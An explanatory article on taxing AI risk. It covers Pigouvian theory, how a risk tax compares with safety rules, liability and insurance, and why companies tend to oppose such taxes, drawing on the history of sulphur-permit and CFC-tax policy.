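# Why AI companies are likely to oppose taxes on AI risk, and how financial interest shapes their positions on regulation

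## What is a tax on AI risk?

A tax on AI risk, or risk tax, would charge companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) according to how much danger their systems pose to other people. The idea comes from the economics of pollution and so far exists only in proposals. Most of the AI taxes that politicians discuss would instead raise money for the state or share out the industry's profits, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. This difference helps predict how companies will respond, because a company's financial interest depends on what makes its bill go up.

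### Externalities and Pigouvian taxes

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who aren't involved in it and that its price doesn't include. The English economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, using factory smoke as one of his examples. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the harm the smoke does to neighbours, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner bore the full cost.

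Pigou's remedy was a tax, and economists now call a tax Pigouvian if it equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If another tonne of smoke does $50 of damage, the tax is $50 a tonne. The owner then cuts smoke wherever cutting costs less than $50 a tonne, and pays the tax on the rest. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that taxes on tobacco and carbon emissions often work similarly.

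Smoke comes out of the chimney every day. The worst harms that people fear from AI, such as a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon, may never happen at all. A tax on them therefore has to work with expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For an AI system the formula is:

tax = change in the probability of harm × size of the harm

The formula uses the *change* in probability so that a developer pays only for the risk its own decision adds, not for the chance of disaster that exists whatever any single company does.

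Suppose that releasing a new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million (0.0001 × $100 billion), so the developer owes that much in tax. If the release is worth less than $10 million to the developer, it will drop the release, and on average everyone is better off. If the developer can halve the added risk with $2 million of safeguards, it will install them, because they save $5 million in tax. If the safeguards cost $7 million, it will pay the full tax instead. By this reasoning, that is also the right choice, since $7 million is too much to spend on preventing $5 million of expected harm.

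The tax gives the company a reason to find out which safeguards are cheap, so officials do not have to know. But officials must quantify the probability and size of the harm, and people disagree about whether anyone can do that for AI.

### Other taxes on AI

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a US research group, sorts the ways Congress could tax AI by purpose: to spread income more fairly, to address specific harms, or to acquire a public stake in AI companies. The best-known proposals mostly serve the first or third purpose.

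Robot taxes are among the oldest proposals for taxing AI. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of academic interest in them to 2017, when Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, suggested considering a tax on robots' work to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs to robots. The Parliament dropped the tax from its final text, but Bill Gates took up the idea in an interview, partly to slow automation and partly to replace lost tax revenue.

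A token tax applies the same idea to chatbots. Tokens are the short pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, and the tax falls on each one that a company processes or sells. One recent US bill would spend the proceeds on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The underlying worry is that governments depend on taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that if AI reduces the demand for human labour, the main burden of taxation will have to move elsewhere.

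Other proposals tax the gains directly. A windfall-profit or excess-profit tax takes a share of profits above some ordinary level. It targets what economists call rent, which is profit beyond what a company needs to stay in business and often comes from a lack of competition. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that generative AI companies make a one-time payment in their own shares, so that the public owns part of them. They justify this by the harms of AI, including the unauthorised use of copyrighted works, but the size of the payment does not depend on how dangerous a company's models are.

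Some taxes on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are Pigouvian. Faivre and Cen report that a utility in Ohio's data-centre corridor told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on the centres' electricity could make their operators pay for such costs. But electricity use is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous, since a data centre that streams films also uses a lot of power.

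*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper published in October 2026, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. None of the 34 headings mentions danger, safety or catastrophe. The nearest are a data-centre emissions tax and a water fee, which charge for ordinary environmental harm. The heading "AI personhood" could cover a charge on harm, because one academic proposal links the two, but the heading itself refers only to legal status. The paper's stated aims include making companies pay their fair share, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking power, but not making AI systems less dangerous. As a rough check, these headings and aims suggest that no one is offering policymakers a tax on danger itself.

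### Rules, lawsuits and insurance

Governments more often deal with danger through safety rules, which require a company to take or avoid some action, such as testing a model before release. A company that follows the rules owes nothing under them for the risk that remains. If a rule made the developer in the example install safeguards that cut the added risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, the remaining expected harm would be $2 million. Under a risk tax, the developer would owe that amount, so it would still have a reason to look for better safeguards.

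Rules also depend on officials choosing the right actions in advance. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, criticizes the European Union's AI law for this reason. The law sorts uses of AI into levels of risk and bans some of them, and he doubts that a legislature's classifications will stay appropriate as the technology changes. He compares AI to alcohol, which the United States banned for a time and now taxes fairly heavily to discourage drinking.

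The comparison is limited because a tax lets a company pay and carry on, which is tolerable for whisky but much less so for harm that nobody can undo. Faivre and Cen worry that companies might come to see a tax on unsafe AI development as a licence. The formula partly addresses this, since a large enough harm produces a tax that no company could afford, which works as a ban. But that only helps if officials set the tax high enough.

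Liability is the duty to pay for damage after it has happened, usually because a court orders it. In theory it gives the same incentive as the tax, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of owing $100 billion costs $10 million on average. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the developer is worth $20 billion, its expected cost from liability is at most $2 million, and the other $8 million of expected harm falls on potential victims. Lawsuits can also be slow. Avi-Yonah recalls that the copyright case over Google's scanning of library books took ten years. Small harms spread over many people may never reach a court, because each victim would have to bring an expensive case.

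Compulsory insurance could close the gap between $2 million and $10 million. If the law made the developer buy cover for the full $100 billion, a competent insurer would charge a premium close to the expected harm plus its own costs, and would charge less for a safer model. That is close to a risk tax with insurers setting the rate. It stops working for the very worst outcomes, such as human extinction, which an insurer could cover very cheaply because nobody would be left to make a claim.

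### Proposals to charge for danger

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares built a proposal around that last problem in 2023. Under what he called "apocalypse insurance", developers would directly pay the people whose lives they were putting at risk, before any disaster. He argued that anyone who believes in free markets should support this to be consistent. Aircraft that fly over a house impose a tiny risk on the people inside, and in principle the airline could buy their consent for a tiny sum. AI developers, in his view, impose a much larger risk and so should pay much more. Soares did not expect any government to adopt the scheme, and he advocated a worldwide halt to AI development instead, enforced by states.

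One reader of the proposal calculated roughly what the AI industry would owe. The reader started from an estimate by forecasters with strong records that AI has a 0.38% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and spread the payments over 77 years. This came to about $100 billion a year, without counting the value of human life itself. By the same arithmetic, anyone whose activities had even a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, which the reader found hard to take seriously.

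The same reader spotted a loophole in Soares's proposal, which would have let companies pay partly in shares of the wealth their AI might one day create. A risk tax changes a company's behaviour only if it is a significant expense now. A company that planned to keep a tenth of a vast future fortune could offer humanity an extra hundredth of it without changing what it does today.

More practical designs tax something that tends to accompany the danger, rather than the danger itself. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to a suggestion that governments tax each request a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving AI systems to run by themselves. Mowshowitz thought the tax would backfire. He argued that most of the danger comes from training very large models, while a single request to a finished model is cheap and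 mostly harmless. He expected a flat charge per request to push customers towards the most powerful model available, so that each taxed request did as much work as possible.

Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, with a rate that rises faster than the size of the model and the computing power and data used to train it. This tax would also be easier to enforce, because large training runs are conspicuous, whereas tax inspectors are unlikely to be able to count requests on private computers and could not collect from an AI system that has escaped human control. As a last resort, an inspector who finds a model in use can ask whether anyone paid the tax on it. Still, he conceded that detecting and monitoring training runs would remain a problem.

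In a report from an AI governance hackathon, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale proposed a formula for a tax meant to slow progress towards AI with general, human-like abilities. The tax would equal the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters (the internal values that a model adjusts as it learns) and by a rate that officials set for each type of data. Models below a threshold would owe nothing. In their example, a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what they assumed the training run cost. At the same rate, a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs would owe very little.

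They differ from Mowshowitz on how steeply the tax should rise. Suppose officials set a very steep scale so that a model of some dangerous size would owe $1 trillion, and then somebody discovers how to get the same abilities from half as many parameters. The bill might fall to $1 million. On a linear scale it would fall to $500 billion, which would still stop the project. A linear scale also removes any advantage from feeding in the data a piece at a time, because the taxes on the pieces add up to the same bill.

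Sammet and Wale call their tax Pigouvian, but one commenter on the forum disputed the label. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so a carbon tax can charge them all at the same rate. The commenter argued that the first company to train a more capable generation of models adds a lot of risk, while companies that follow with similar or weaker models add less. On that view, the tax should depend on how close a model is to the most advanced one, because a fixed scale would keep taxing models that no longer added much risk.

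A tax on model size also gives developers no reason to build models carefully. Two companies that train equally large models owe the same amount, even if one spends a year on safeguards and the other skips them. The tax does make large models more expensive to build, which may be all its supporters want.

A proposal from tax law, by Avi-Yonah and colleagues, does reward care. They would treat an AI program as a legal person, as the law already treats a corporation, and have its owner place it in a separate company. Officials would score the program on indices of harm, and the tax rate on its income would rise with the score. Avi-Yonah suggests measuring how much copyrighted material went into the training data, or how often the program makes up false statements. The countries where the users live would collect the tax, since servers are easier to move than large populations of users. He adds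 that an ideal tax of this kind would raise no money, because the behaviour it targets would have disappeared.

The tax on a program would fall as its score improved, and in this respect the design is closer to a risk tax than taxes on training are. But the indices measure harms that happen frequently. Officials could sample false statements, for example, because they occur every day. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so an index for it would have to rely on someone's estimate of its probability.

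Faivre and Cen provide the broadest treatment of the subject, and one of the most recent. They argue that governments have three good reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by pricing it, to share the costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight. They stress that taxes are also practical, because tax authorities already know how to audit companies and the US Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other laws often need a supermajority to get past a filibuster. They also expect problems with measurement, with companies moving their work to places that tax it less, and with lobbying that weakens the tax. They conclude that taxes can usefully complement other kinds of AI regulation without replacing them.

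Catastrophic risk can be counted among AI's externalities. The companies building the most advanced models keep the profits, while the rest of society and future generations share the danger, and the price of a model doesn't reflect that danger. The public's fear can also be counted as an externality, because people live with it whether or not a disaster happens.

As a remedy, however, they suggest excess-profit and windfall taxes, which they acknowledge "do not price particular externalities at the margin". They avoid taxing by size because companies would restructure their models to stay just under any threshold. That is a fair objection to the training taxes. But they also hold that a tax corrects behaviour better the more directly it targets the harmful activity, and by that standard a tax on profits is a weak choice. Their other idea, a lower tax for systems that do well on safety tests,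 is closer to a tax on danger, though they warn that a company could learn to pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk.

A charge based on profit would currently collect nothing from three of the leading AI developers, however dangerous their models were. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. This problem applies to the harm indices as well as to an excess-profit tax.

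## Why would a company fear a risk tax more than a safety rule?

A risk tax and a safety rule can lead a company to install the same safeguards but cost it very different amounts. Economists worked this out by studying pollution. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) compares eight kinds of policy, including taxes, regulations, permits and legal liability, and shows that a government could design all eight to be equally efficient, although they would differ in who gained and who paid. A company that wants to protect its profits will mostly judge a policy by who pays.

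### Paying for the risk that remains

Suppose a developer plans a release with an expected harm of $3 billion, and safeguards costing $1 billion would reduce that harm to $1 billion. A rule requiring the safeguards would cost the developer $1 billion. Under a tax equal to the expected harm, the developer would choose to install the same safeguards, because they would cut its tax by $2 billion. But it would still owe $1 billion for the remaining harm, so it would pay $2 billion in total for the same level of safety.

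The second billion reflects a real cost, the expected harm that remains after the safeguards. Under the rule, the people at risk bear that harm without compensation. Under the tax, the developer pays for both the safeguards and the remaining harm, which together make up the release's full cost to society. The rule therefore saves the developer $1 billion compared with the tax.

Better safeguards would shrink this difference but not remove it. If spending another $400 million on safeguards would halve the remaining harm, a taxed developer would spend it, and its total bill would fall to $1.9 billion. That is still $900 million more than the rule costs.

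The difference can also decide whether the release happens at all. If the release would earn the developer $1.5 billion before these costs, the developer would make $500 million under the rule but lose $500 million under the tax, so the tax would make it cancel. By Pigou's reasoning it should cancel, since the release costs society $2 billion and is worth $1.5 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that, for this reason, safety rules leave companies too willing to take up risky activities. A company with many such projects would fear that a risk tax could force it to cancel some of them, as well as raise its costs.

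*The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) attributes the "virtually unanimous opposition by private industry to pollution taxes" to firms having to pay for the pollution they still emit.

Companies may prefer a safety rule to a tax even when the rule is wasteful. Economists often object that officials order expensive precautions where cheap ones would do, and that is often true. But Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, report that some studies found the extra cost of badly designed pollution rules to be small compared with the tax that companies would have owed. In the AI example, officials could demand $1.9 billion of safeguards where $1 billion would have been enough, and the developer would still be better off with the rule.

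### Losses larger than the company

A risk tax could cost an AI developer more than the liability it replaced, because courts can't make a company pay more than it owns, and the worst harms from AI could cost far more than that. If courts could make the developer pay for every harm it caused, replacing liability with the tax would cost it nothing extra.

Suppose a company's systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A risk tax would charge it the full $1 billion. The $900 million difference works like a subsidy from the potential victims, and the company would lose it under the tax.

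Lawyers call someone who can't pay the damages they owe "judgment proof", and Shavell worked out how such people behave. A person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear power plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

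The AI company would make the same mistake. Suppose it could halve the chance of disaster for $200 million a year. That would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $50 million in expected damages, so a company that looked only at its own finances would refuse. Under a risk tax, it would save $500 million in tax and accept. Shavell proves a general version of this for strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. He shows that people with very few assets take no care, and that above that level, people with more assets take more care.

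A risk tax would therefore take more from a smaller company than from a larger one with equally dangerous systems. A company worth $500 billion would lose a subsidy of $500 million a year, while one worth more than $1 trillion would have no subsidy to lose, because it could pay for the whole disaster.

Even a very large company benefits if the law holds it liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence law gives companies a stronger incentive to be careful, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability completely. That also means the company pays nothing for the risk that remains. A careful company worth $2 trillion would expect to owe nothing for the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, so the risk tax would be a new bill of $1 billion a year.

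Companies would probably oppose other ways of closing the gap too. If the law made the $100 billion company insure itself for the full $1 trillion, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the company would never have borne. Shavell says this is why such companies don't buy enough insurance voluntarily. He adds that insurance can make safety worse if the insurer can't see how careful its customer is. For example, a fully insured utility might cut back on training its operators if that didn't affect its premium.

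A government could instead bar any company that doesn't own enough to pay for a disaster. Shavell objects that this would shut out too many companies. He imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A requirement to own $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell again warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such requirements could keep out parties with few assets. In AI, a $1 trillion requirement would exclude all but a few technology giants, and those companies might not oppose it.

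These calculations count only a company's financial losses. The people who run it may also fear prison, disgrace or dying in the disaster, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties partly because some people would risk their assets but not their freedom. Executives may therefore want more safety than an expected loss of $100 million would justify. That gives them a reason to spend on safeguards, but little reason to welcome an extra bill of $900 million a year.

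### When the bill arrives

Unprofitable developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would owe nothing under a tax on profits until they became profitable, but they would owe a risk tax as soon as they did something dangerous.

Suppose a developer loses $5 billion a year and creates $1 billion a year in expected harm. A risk tax would take $1 billion a year, which the developer would have to raise from investors on top of the $5 billion it already needs. If investors value the company at $100 billion, its owners would have to give up about 1% of the company every year to pay the tax.

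A tax due years from now also costs less in today's money. If investors expect a return of 15% a year, a tax of $1 billion due in ten years costs them about $250 million now. If the company has only a 50% chance of having profits to tax by then, the expected cost falls to about $125 million. A founder could sincerely support such a windfall tax and still fight a risk tax of $1 billion payable this year. An unprofitable company's support for "taxing AI" is therefore weak evidence of how it would view a risk tax.

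A risk tax and safeguards both cost money now, so the timing of the tax is a weaker reason to prefer a safety rule than to prefer liability, which costs a company nothing unless the harm happens. When a company compares the tax with a safety rule, timing matters mainly because the larger bill is harder to pay immediately.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable and could pay a risk tax out of income. They have a different reason to dislike a tax based on expected harm, because they couldn't lower it by buying equipment, as they can with income tax. Ramzanali reports that these five received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and gives effective tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against the official 21%. One of the breaks that has helped fund the AI boom lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment early.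 A company can therefore lower its income tax by buying more chips, but if it used them to train more dangerous models, its risk tax would go up.

### Rules that raise profits

A safety rule can cost an industry less than a tax would. If the rule limits how much the industry sells, it can even leave companies richer than they would be with no regulation.

In a simple example, many companies compete in a market. Each unit costs 40 to supply, including an ordinary return for investors, and causes 20 of harm to outsiders. The price buyers will pay is 100 minus the number of units on sale. With no policy, competition pushes the price down to 40 and companies sell 60 units. A price that included the harm would be 60, and companies would sell 40 units. The government can reach this outcome by taxing each unit by 20 or by giving companies free quotas that total 40 units.

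| | No policy | Tax of 20 per unit | Free quota of 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Units sold | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Harm to outsiders | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Rent kept by companies | 0 | 0 | 800 |

Buyers pay 60 under both policies, and outsiders suffer the same harm. The policies differ in who gets the extra 20 on each of the 40 units, or 800 in total. The treasury collects it under the tax, while the companies keep it as rent under the quota. As a cartel, the companies would sell 30 units at a price of 70 and make 900. The quota gives them most of that profit, and the government enforces the limit on output.

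The rent lasts only if the government keeps newcomers out. Suppose there are ten companies with a quota of 4 units each. If new companies can also claim 4 units each, five more will join, sales will return to 60 units and the price will fall back to 40. Both the rent and the reduction in harm will disappear. Established companies therefore want both the quota and a limit on entry.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1975 paper *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* used this idea to explain why governments so often controlled pollution with direct rules when most economists recommended taxes. In their model, as Keohane and colleagues summarise it, many identical firms start out earning no rent and can cut pollution only by producing less. A limit on each firm's pollution lowers the industry's output and pushes the price above the average cost. If the limit isn't too severe, every firm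 then earns rent and may prefer the rule to no regulation at all. Even if the limit is severe enough to cause losses, firms prefer it to a tax, which would charge them for pollution that used to be free. Buchanan and Tullock simply assumed that the industry would get the policy it preferred.

In the table, companies earn no rent with or without the tax, so it harms them only in the short run. Keohane and colleagues point out that firms lose money when a tax first takes effect and keep losing it until enough of them have left the industry for the price to recover. An AI company that has already paid for its data centres would be in a similar position, because it couldn't get that money back by leaving.

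Yohe (1976), in *Polluters profits and political response*, objected that Buchanan and Tullock's quota wasn't economically equivalent to their tax, because it let firms keep money that the tax would have collected. With a truly equivalent quota, he argued, firms would no longer prefer quotas and economists would no longer prefer taxes. In the example above, the government could sell the 40 units of quota rather than give them away. Companies would bid up to 20 for each unit, the treasury would collect 800, and the companies would have no reason to favour the quota. Yohe is right, so the prediction that companies will prefer a quota holds only for quotas they get free.

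Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found a mistake in Buchanan and Tullock's original paper. Buchanan and Tullock said that when two people harm each other by consuming the same product, one of them might prefer equal quotas to a tax. Main and Baird showed that both would prefer the tax if the government shared the revenue equally between them and they valued it in full.

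An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose two neighbours each burn 60 units of a smoky fuel that costs 40 a unit, and the government adds a tax of 20 a unit. Each cuts back in proportion to the tax. One can easily switch to something else and cuts back to 30 units, while the other cuts back only to 50. The government collects 1,600 and returns 800 to each. Before counting the benefit of cleaner air, the tax leaves the flexible neighbour 100 worse off and the other 300 worse off. Quotas of 40 units each would clean the air equally but leave them about 133 and 400 worse off, so both prefer the tax.

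If the government spends the money on things the neighbours value at only half of what they cost, the tax costs the neighbours 500 and 700, and both prefer the quotas. The flexible neighbour switches to preferring the quotas once they value the returned money at less than about 96% of its face value.

Main and Baird thought this explained why people accept quotas. Buchanan and Tullock admitted the mistake but said their basic argument still held. For companies, the point about revenue strengthens the argument, because a government would probably spend the proceeds of a risk tax on the public, and an AI company would place almost no value on its share of those benefits.

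There is little evidence that rules enrich companies. Keohane and colleagues describe a study by Maloney and McCormick (1982), who extended the theory to firms that can also cut pollution by changing their technology, and showed that such firms still gain from regulation under some conditions. Maloney and McCormick also found from share prices that US limits on cotton dust in workplaces had raised the value of cotton producers. A more comprehensive 1986 study by Hughes, Magat and Ricks reached the opposite conclusion. Keohane and colleagues add that hardly anyone had tested directly whether firms lobby harder for a policy when they have more to gain from it.

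Oates and Portney also reject the stronger claim that industries are behind most environmental rules. They accept that companies sometimes shape a rule to suit themselves. But they think the rules exist mainly because people worry about pollution, and that the rules often impose significant costs on polluters.

AI companies could expect rent from only some kinds of safety rule. Fullerton and Metcalf (2001), in *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions*, distinguish rules that create rents for private firms by restricting quantity from rules that create none. A law that limited how many companies could train the largest models would probably enrich the companies allowed to do so. A law that made every developer test its models before release would create little or no rent, unless the tests were so expensive that they kept newcomers out. Rent is therefore a good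 explanation for why a company would prefer licences and caps to a tax. A preference for ordinary testing requirements is better explained by the fact that a tax would also charge the company for the risk that remains after it complies.

### Competing for the revenue

Keohane and colleagues describe the choice of policy as a market. Companies, environmental groups, workers and consumers demand the policies they like, and legislators supply support in return for votes, donations and other help. The theory predicts that companies will prefer ordinary standards and free permits to taxes and auctioned permits. Lobbyists also have their own reason to resist a new system, because it would make their years of learning the existing rules less valuable.

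Citizens have the opposite interest from companies, so the companies' preference doesn't settle what governments will do. Aidt and Dutta (2004) point out that a pollution tax transfers money from the industry to citizens, while free permits don't. But each citizen gains little. Keohane and colleagues give the example of US support for peanut growers in the 1980s, which cost each consumer $1.23 a year and brought each farmer $11,100, so the farmers had a strong reason to defend the scheme and hardly any consumer had a reason to fight it. Similarly, a risk tax would charge a few developers billions of dollars, while millions of people would each gain a little safety and a little revenue.

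Large groups sometimes organise. Oates and Portney note that environmental groups have become far more powerful than this reasoning would suggest. They also describe a 1998 model by Aidt in which every interest has a lobby that represents its members faithfully. The government wants both donations and public welfare, and the competing donations lead it to choose a tax equal to the harm. On that view, companies defeat such taxes because the people who would benefit haven't organised, and public alarm about AI could lead them to do so.

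A tax also raises revenue that people will fight over. The economist William Nordhaus argued that a tax leaves less room for corruption than permits do, because permits are valuable assets that companies will fight over. MacKenzie, in *Prices versus quantities with distributional rent seeking*, replies that tax revenue is also a valuable asset, and that everyone in the economy can fight over it. Money from selling pollution permits is just as tempting. New York State, for example, used permit auction money it had intended for energy efficiency to reduce its budget deficit.

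In MacKenzie's model, each contestant's share of the prize equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. If N equal contestants compete for a prize of R, they settle on these amounts:

spending by each = (N − 1) ÷ N² × R

total spending = (N − 1) ÷ N × R

Suppose that four companies share the market above and that, of the 100 organised groups in the whole economy, only these four compete for the free quotas, which are worth the full 800 in rent. Each company spends 150 on lobbying and receives quota worth 200, so it comes out 50 ahead. Together they gain 200, because lobbying has used up the other 600, or three-quarters of the rent.

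If the government raises the 800 with a tax, all 100 groups can compete for it, and each spends 7.92 on lobbying to win 8. Together, the four companies get back 32 of the 800 but spend almost that much on lobbying. Since they can expect to gain almost nothing from lobbying over how the revenue is spent, they have more reason to oppose the tax itself.

A politician who cared only about attracting lobbyists, however, would prefer the tax, because the contest over its revenue draws 792 in lobbying, while the contest over free quotas draws 600. But if a law reserves more than about 24% of the revenue for a fixed purpose, or bureaucracy uses up that much, lobbyists have less to compete for and the politician would prefer free quotas. Reserving that much revenue protects it from lobbyists but loses this politician's support for the tax.

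These results are only a rough guide to AI. MacKenzie assumes that all contestants are equally good at lobbying, but a technology giant and a small charity are not. He also deliberately leaves out lobbying over how strict the policy should be. An AI company would probably lobby mostly over that, since a lower tax rate would save it far more than a share of the revenue could bring in.

### Where the prediction fails

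A company will prefer a risk tax if the rule is expensive enough. Suppose officials insisted on safeguards costing $2.5 billion when safeguards costing $1 billion would reduce the harm by the same amount. The developer in the opening example would pay $2.5 billion under the rule and $2 billion under the tax, so it should support the tax. Similarly, if the release were worth $5 billion and the developer expected the government to ban it, the developer would be willing to pay $2 billion to go ahead. AI companies may therefore become more supportive of a risk tax as the likely alternatives become harsher.

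Companies also have less reason to object to a tax if their customers end up paying it. In the market above, buyers paid the whole tax once companies had adjusted, and Keohane and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that companies generally pass on some of a pollution tax. Who ends up bearing a tax, which economists call its incidence, depends on how much competition there is. If a single company controlled the same market, it would sell 30 units at a price of 70 and make a profit of 900. With a tax of 20 per unit, it would charge 80 and sell 20 units. Its customers would bear half of the tax on each unit, and its profit would fall to 400.

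How much of the tax a company can pass on to customers also depends on what triggers it. Suppose the company that controls the market has to pay a fixed 300 to release a model. Because the charge doesn't depend on sales, the company's most profitable price is still 70, and it bears the whole 300 itself. Customers would pay more only later, and only if the charge left them with fewer companies to choose from. A risk tax on training runs or releases would work like this, so developers would find it harder to pass on than a charge for each use of a model. It would be harder still if some of their rivals were abroad and paid no tax.

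Returning the revenue to the industry can remove the objection almost completely. If the government gave back the $1 billion it collected for remaining risk, the tax would cost an average developer no more than the rule. How the government returns the money matters, because a company that got back exactly what it had paid would have no reason to be careful.

The prediction also assumes that officials charge for the true expected harm. Suppose they estimated the harm in the opening example at $300 million when it was really $3 billion. The developer would pay the $300 million, skip the $1 billion of safeguards and be $700 million better off than under the rule. A company might welcome a risk tax if it expected officials to be timid, or expected to help write their estimates.

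## What happened when other industries faced taxes on the harm they cause?

No government has taxed AI risk, so the best evidence of how AI companies would respond comes from industries that pollute. Companies in those industries usually opposed paying for the harm they caused, and they often avoided paying by defeating a tax or getting pollution permits for free. They sometimes failed, as in 1989, when the US Congress taxed chemicals that destroy the ozone layer at about twice their price. Congress later raised the rate.

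### Free permits for power stations

The Nixon administration wanted to tax the sulphur in coal, which pollutes the air when power stations burn it. Yandle (1989), in *Taxation, Political Action, and Superfund*, recounts how the plan failed in Congress, where one committee handled pollution, another handled taxes, and both had bigger priorities. Industry also opposed the tax, because companies already had to install pollution controls and objected to paying again for the pollution that remained. Many environmental groups disliked it too, because they saw it as a licence to pollute.

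In 1990 Congress took another approach to sulphur dioxide, which was causing acid rain. It capped power stations' emissions and issued permits, each good for one ton. The 263 dirtiest generating units had to comply from 1995, and almost all other fossil-fuel units from 2000. Owners who cut their emissions could sell or save their spare permits. Those who emitted more than their permits allowed owed a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton.

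Keohane and colleagues report that the government auctioned less than 3% of the permits and gave the rest to existing polluters, a practice known as grandfathering. Auctioning all the permits would have charged companies for every ton they emitted, much as a tax does.

The cap from 2000 was 8.95 million tons a year, so if permits sold for $200 each, auctioning them all would have cost the industry about $1.8 billion a year. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, put the programme's actual cost at between $500 million and $2 billion a year. Even at the top of that range, a full auction at $200 would have nearly doubled the industry's costs.

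Schmalensee and Stavins say that power companies and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed an auction of permits. That opposition was never tested, because nobody was then making the main economic argument for auctions, that the proceeds can replace more damaging taxes. *Lessons From the American Experiment With Market-Based Environmental Policies* (Stavins, 2001) cites an estimate that using the proceeds this way would have cut the programme's cost by 25%. Regulators based electricity prices on companies' costs at the time, so legislators expected free permits to benefit customers. The case is therefore better evidence that companies resist paying than that they seek windfalls.

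The free permits did give people something to lobby for. MacKenzie describes a "ratchet" in the law that kept the total fixed, so extra permits for one state meant fewer for the others. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, find clear signs of this lobbying in how Congress divided the permits, although simple theories of lobbying don't fully explain the result.

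The programme still cut pollution, although the industry avoided most of the bill. Emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Free permits still give their owners a reason to pollute less, because owners can sell the permits they don't use.

Not all companies prefer grandfathering, because it favours those with the largest existing share. Keohane and colleagues give the example of a 1986 proposal by US regulators to let airlines keep their take-off and landing slots at four crowded airports and trade them. The large airlines, which held most of the slots, supported the plan. Smaller airlines that wanted to expand, such as People Express, asked for an auction or a lottery instead. Grandfathering can also give companies a reason to pollute more now, if they expect their future permits to depend on how much they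 polluted in the past.

### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

Before the United States taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, it limited them with free quotas. The Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, required it to limit production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies quotas based on their production and consumption in 1986. DuPont, one of the largest producers, supported free quotas and opposed auctioning them.

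In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*, Hembra (1989), of Congress's audit office, told a Senate subcommittee that the EPA feared its quotas on ozone-depleting chemicals would bring producers large windfall profits and encourage them to delay safer substitutes. The EPA was considering a fee or an auction, but a court might decide that either was a tax, which only Congress could impose. Hembra suggested that Congress act instead.

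Congress passed a tax later that year. The tax on each pound of a chemical was a base rate multiplied by a measure of how much ozone the chemical destroyed. The measure was 1 for CFC-12, a common coolant, and 10 for one of the halons. The base rate was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to the New Rules Project's *US domestic phaseout of CFC's*.

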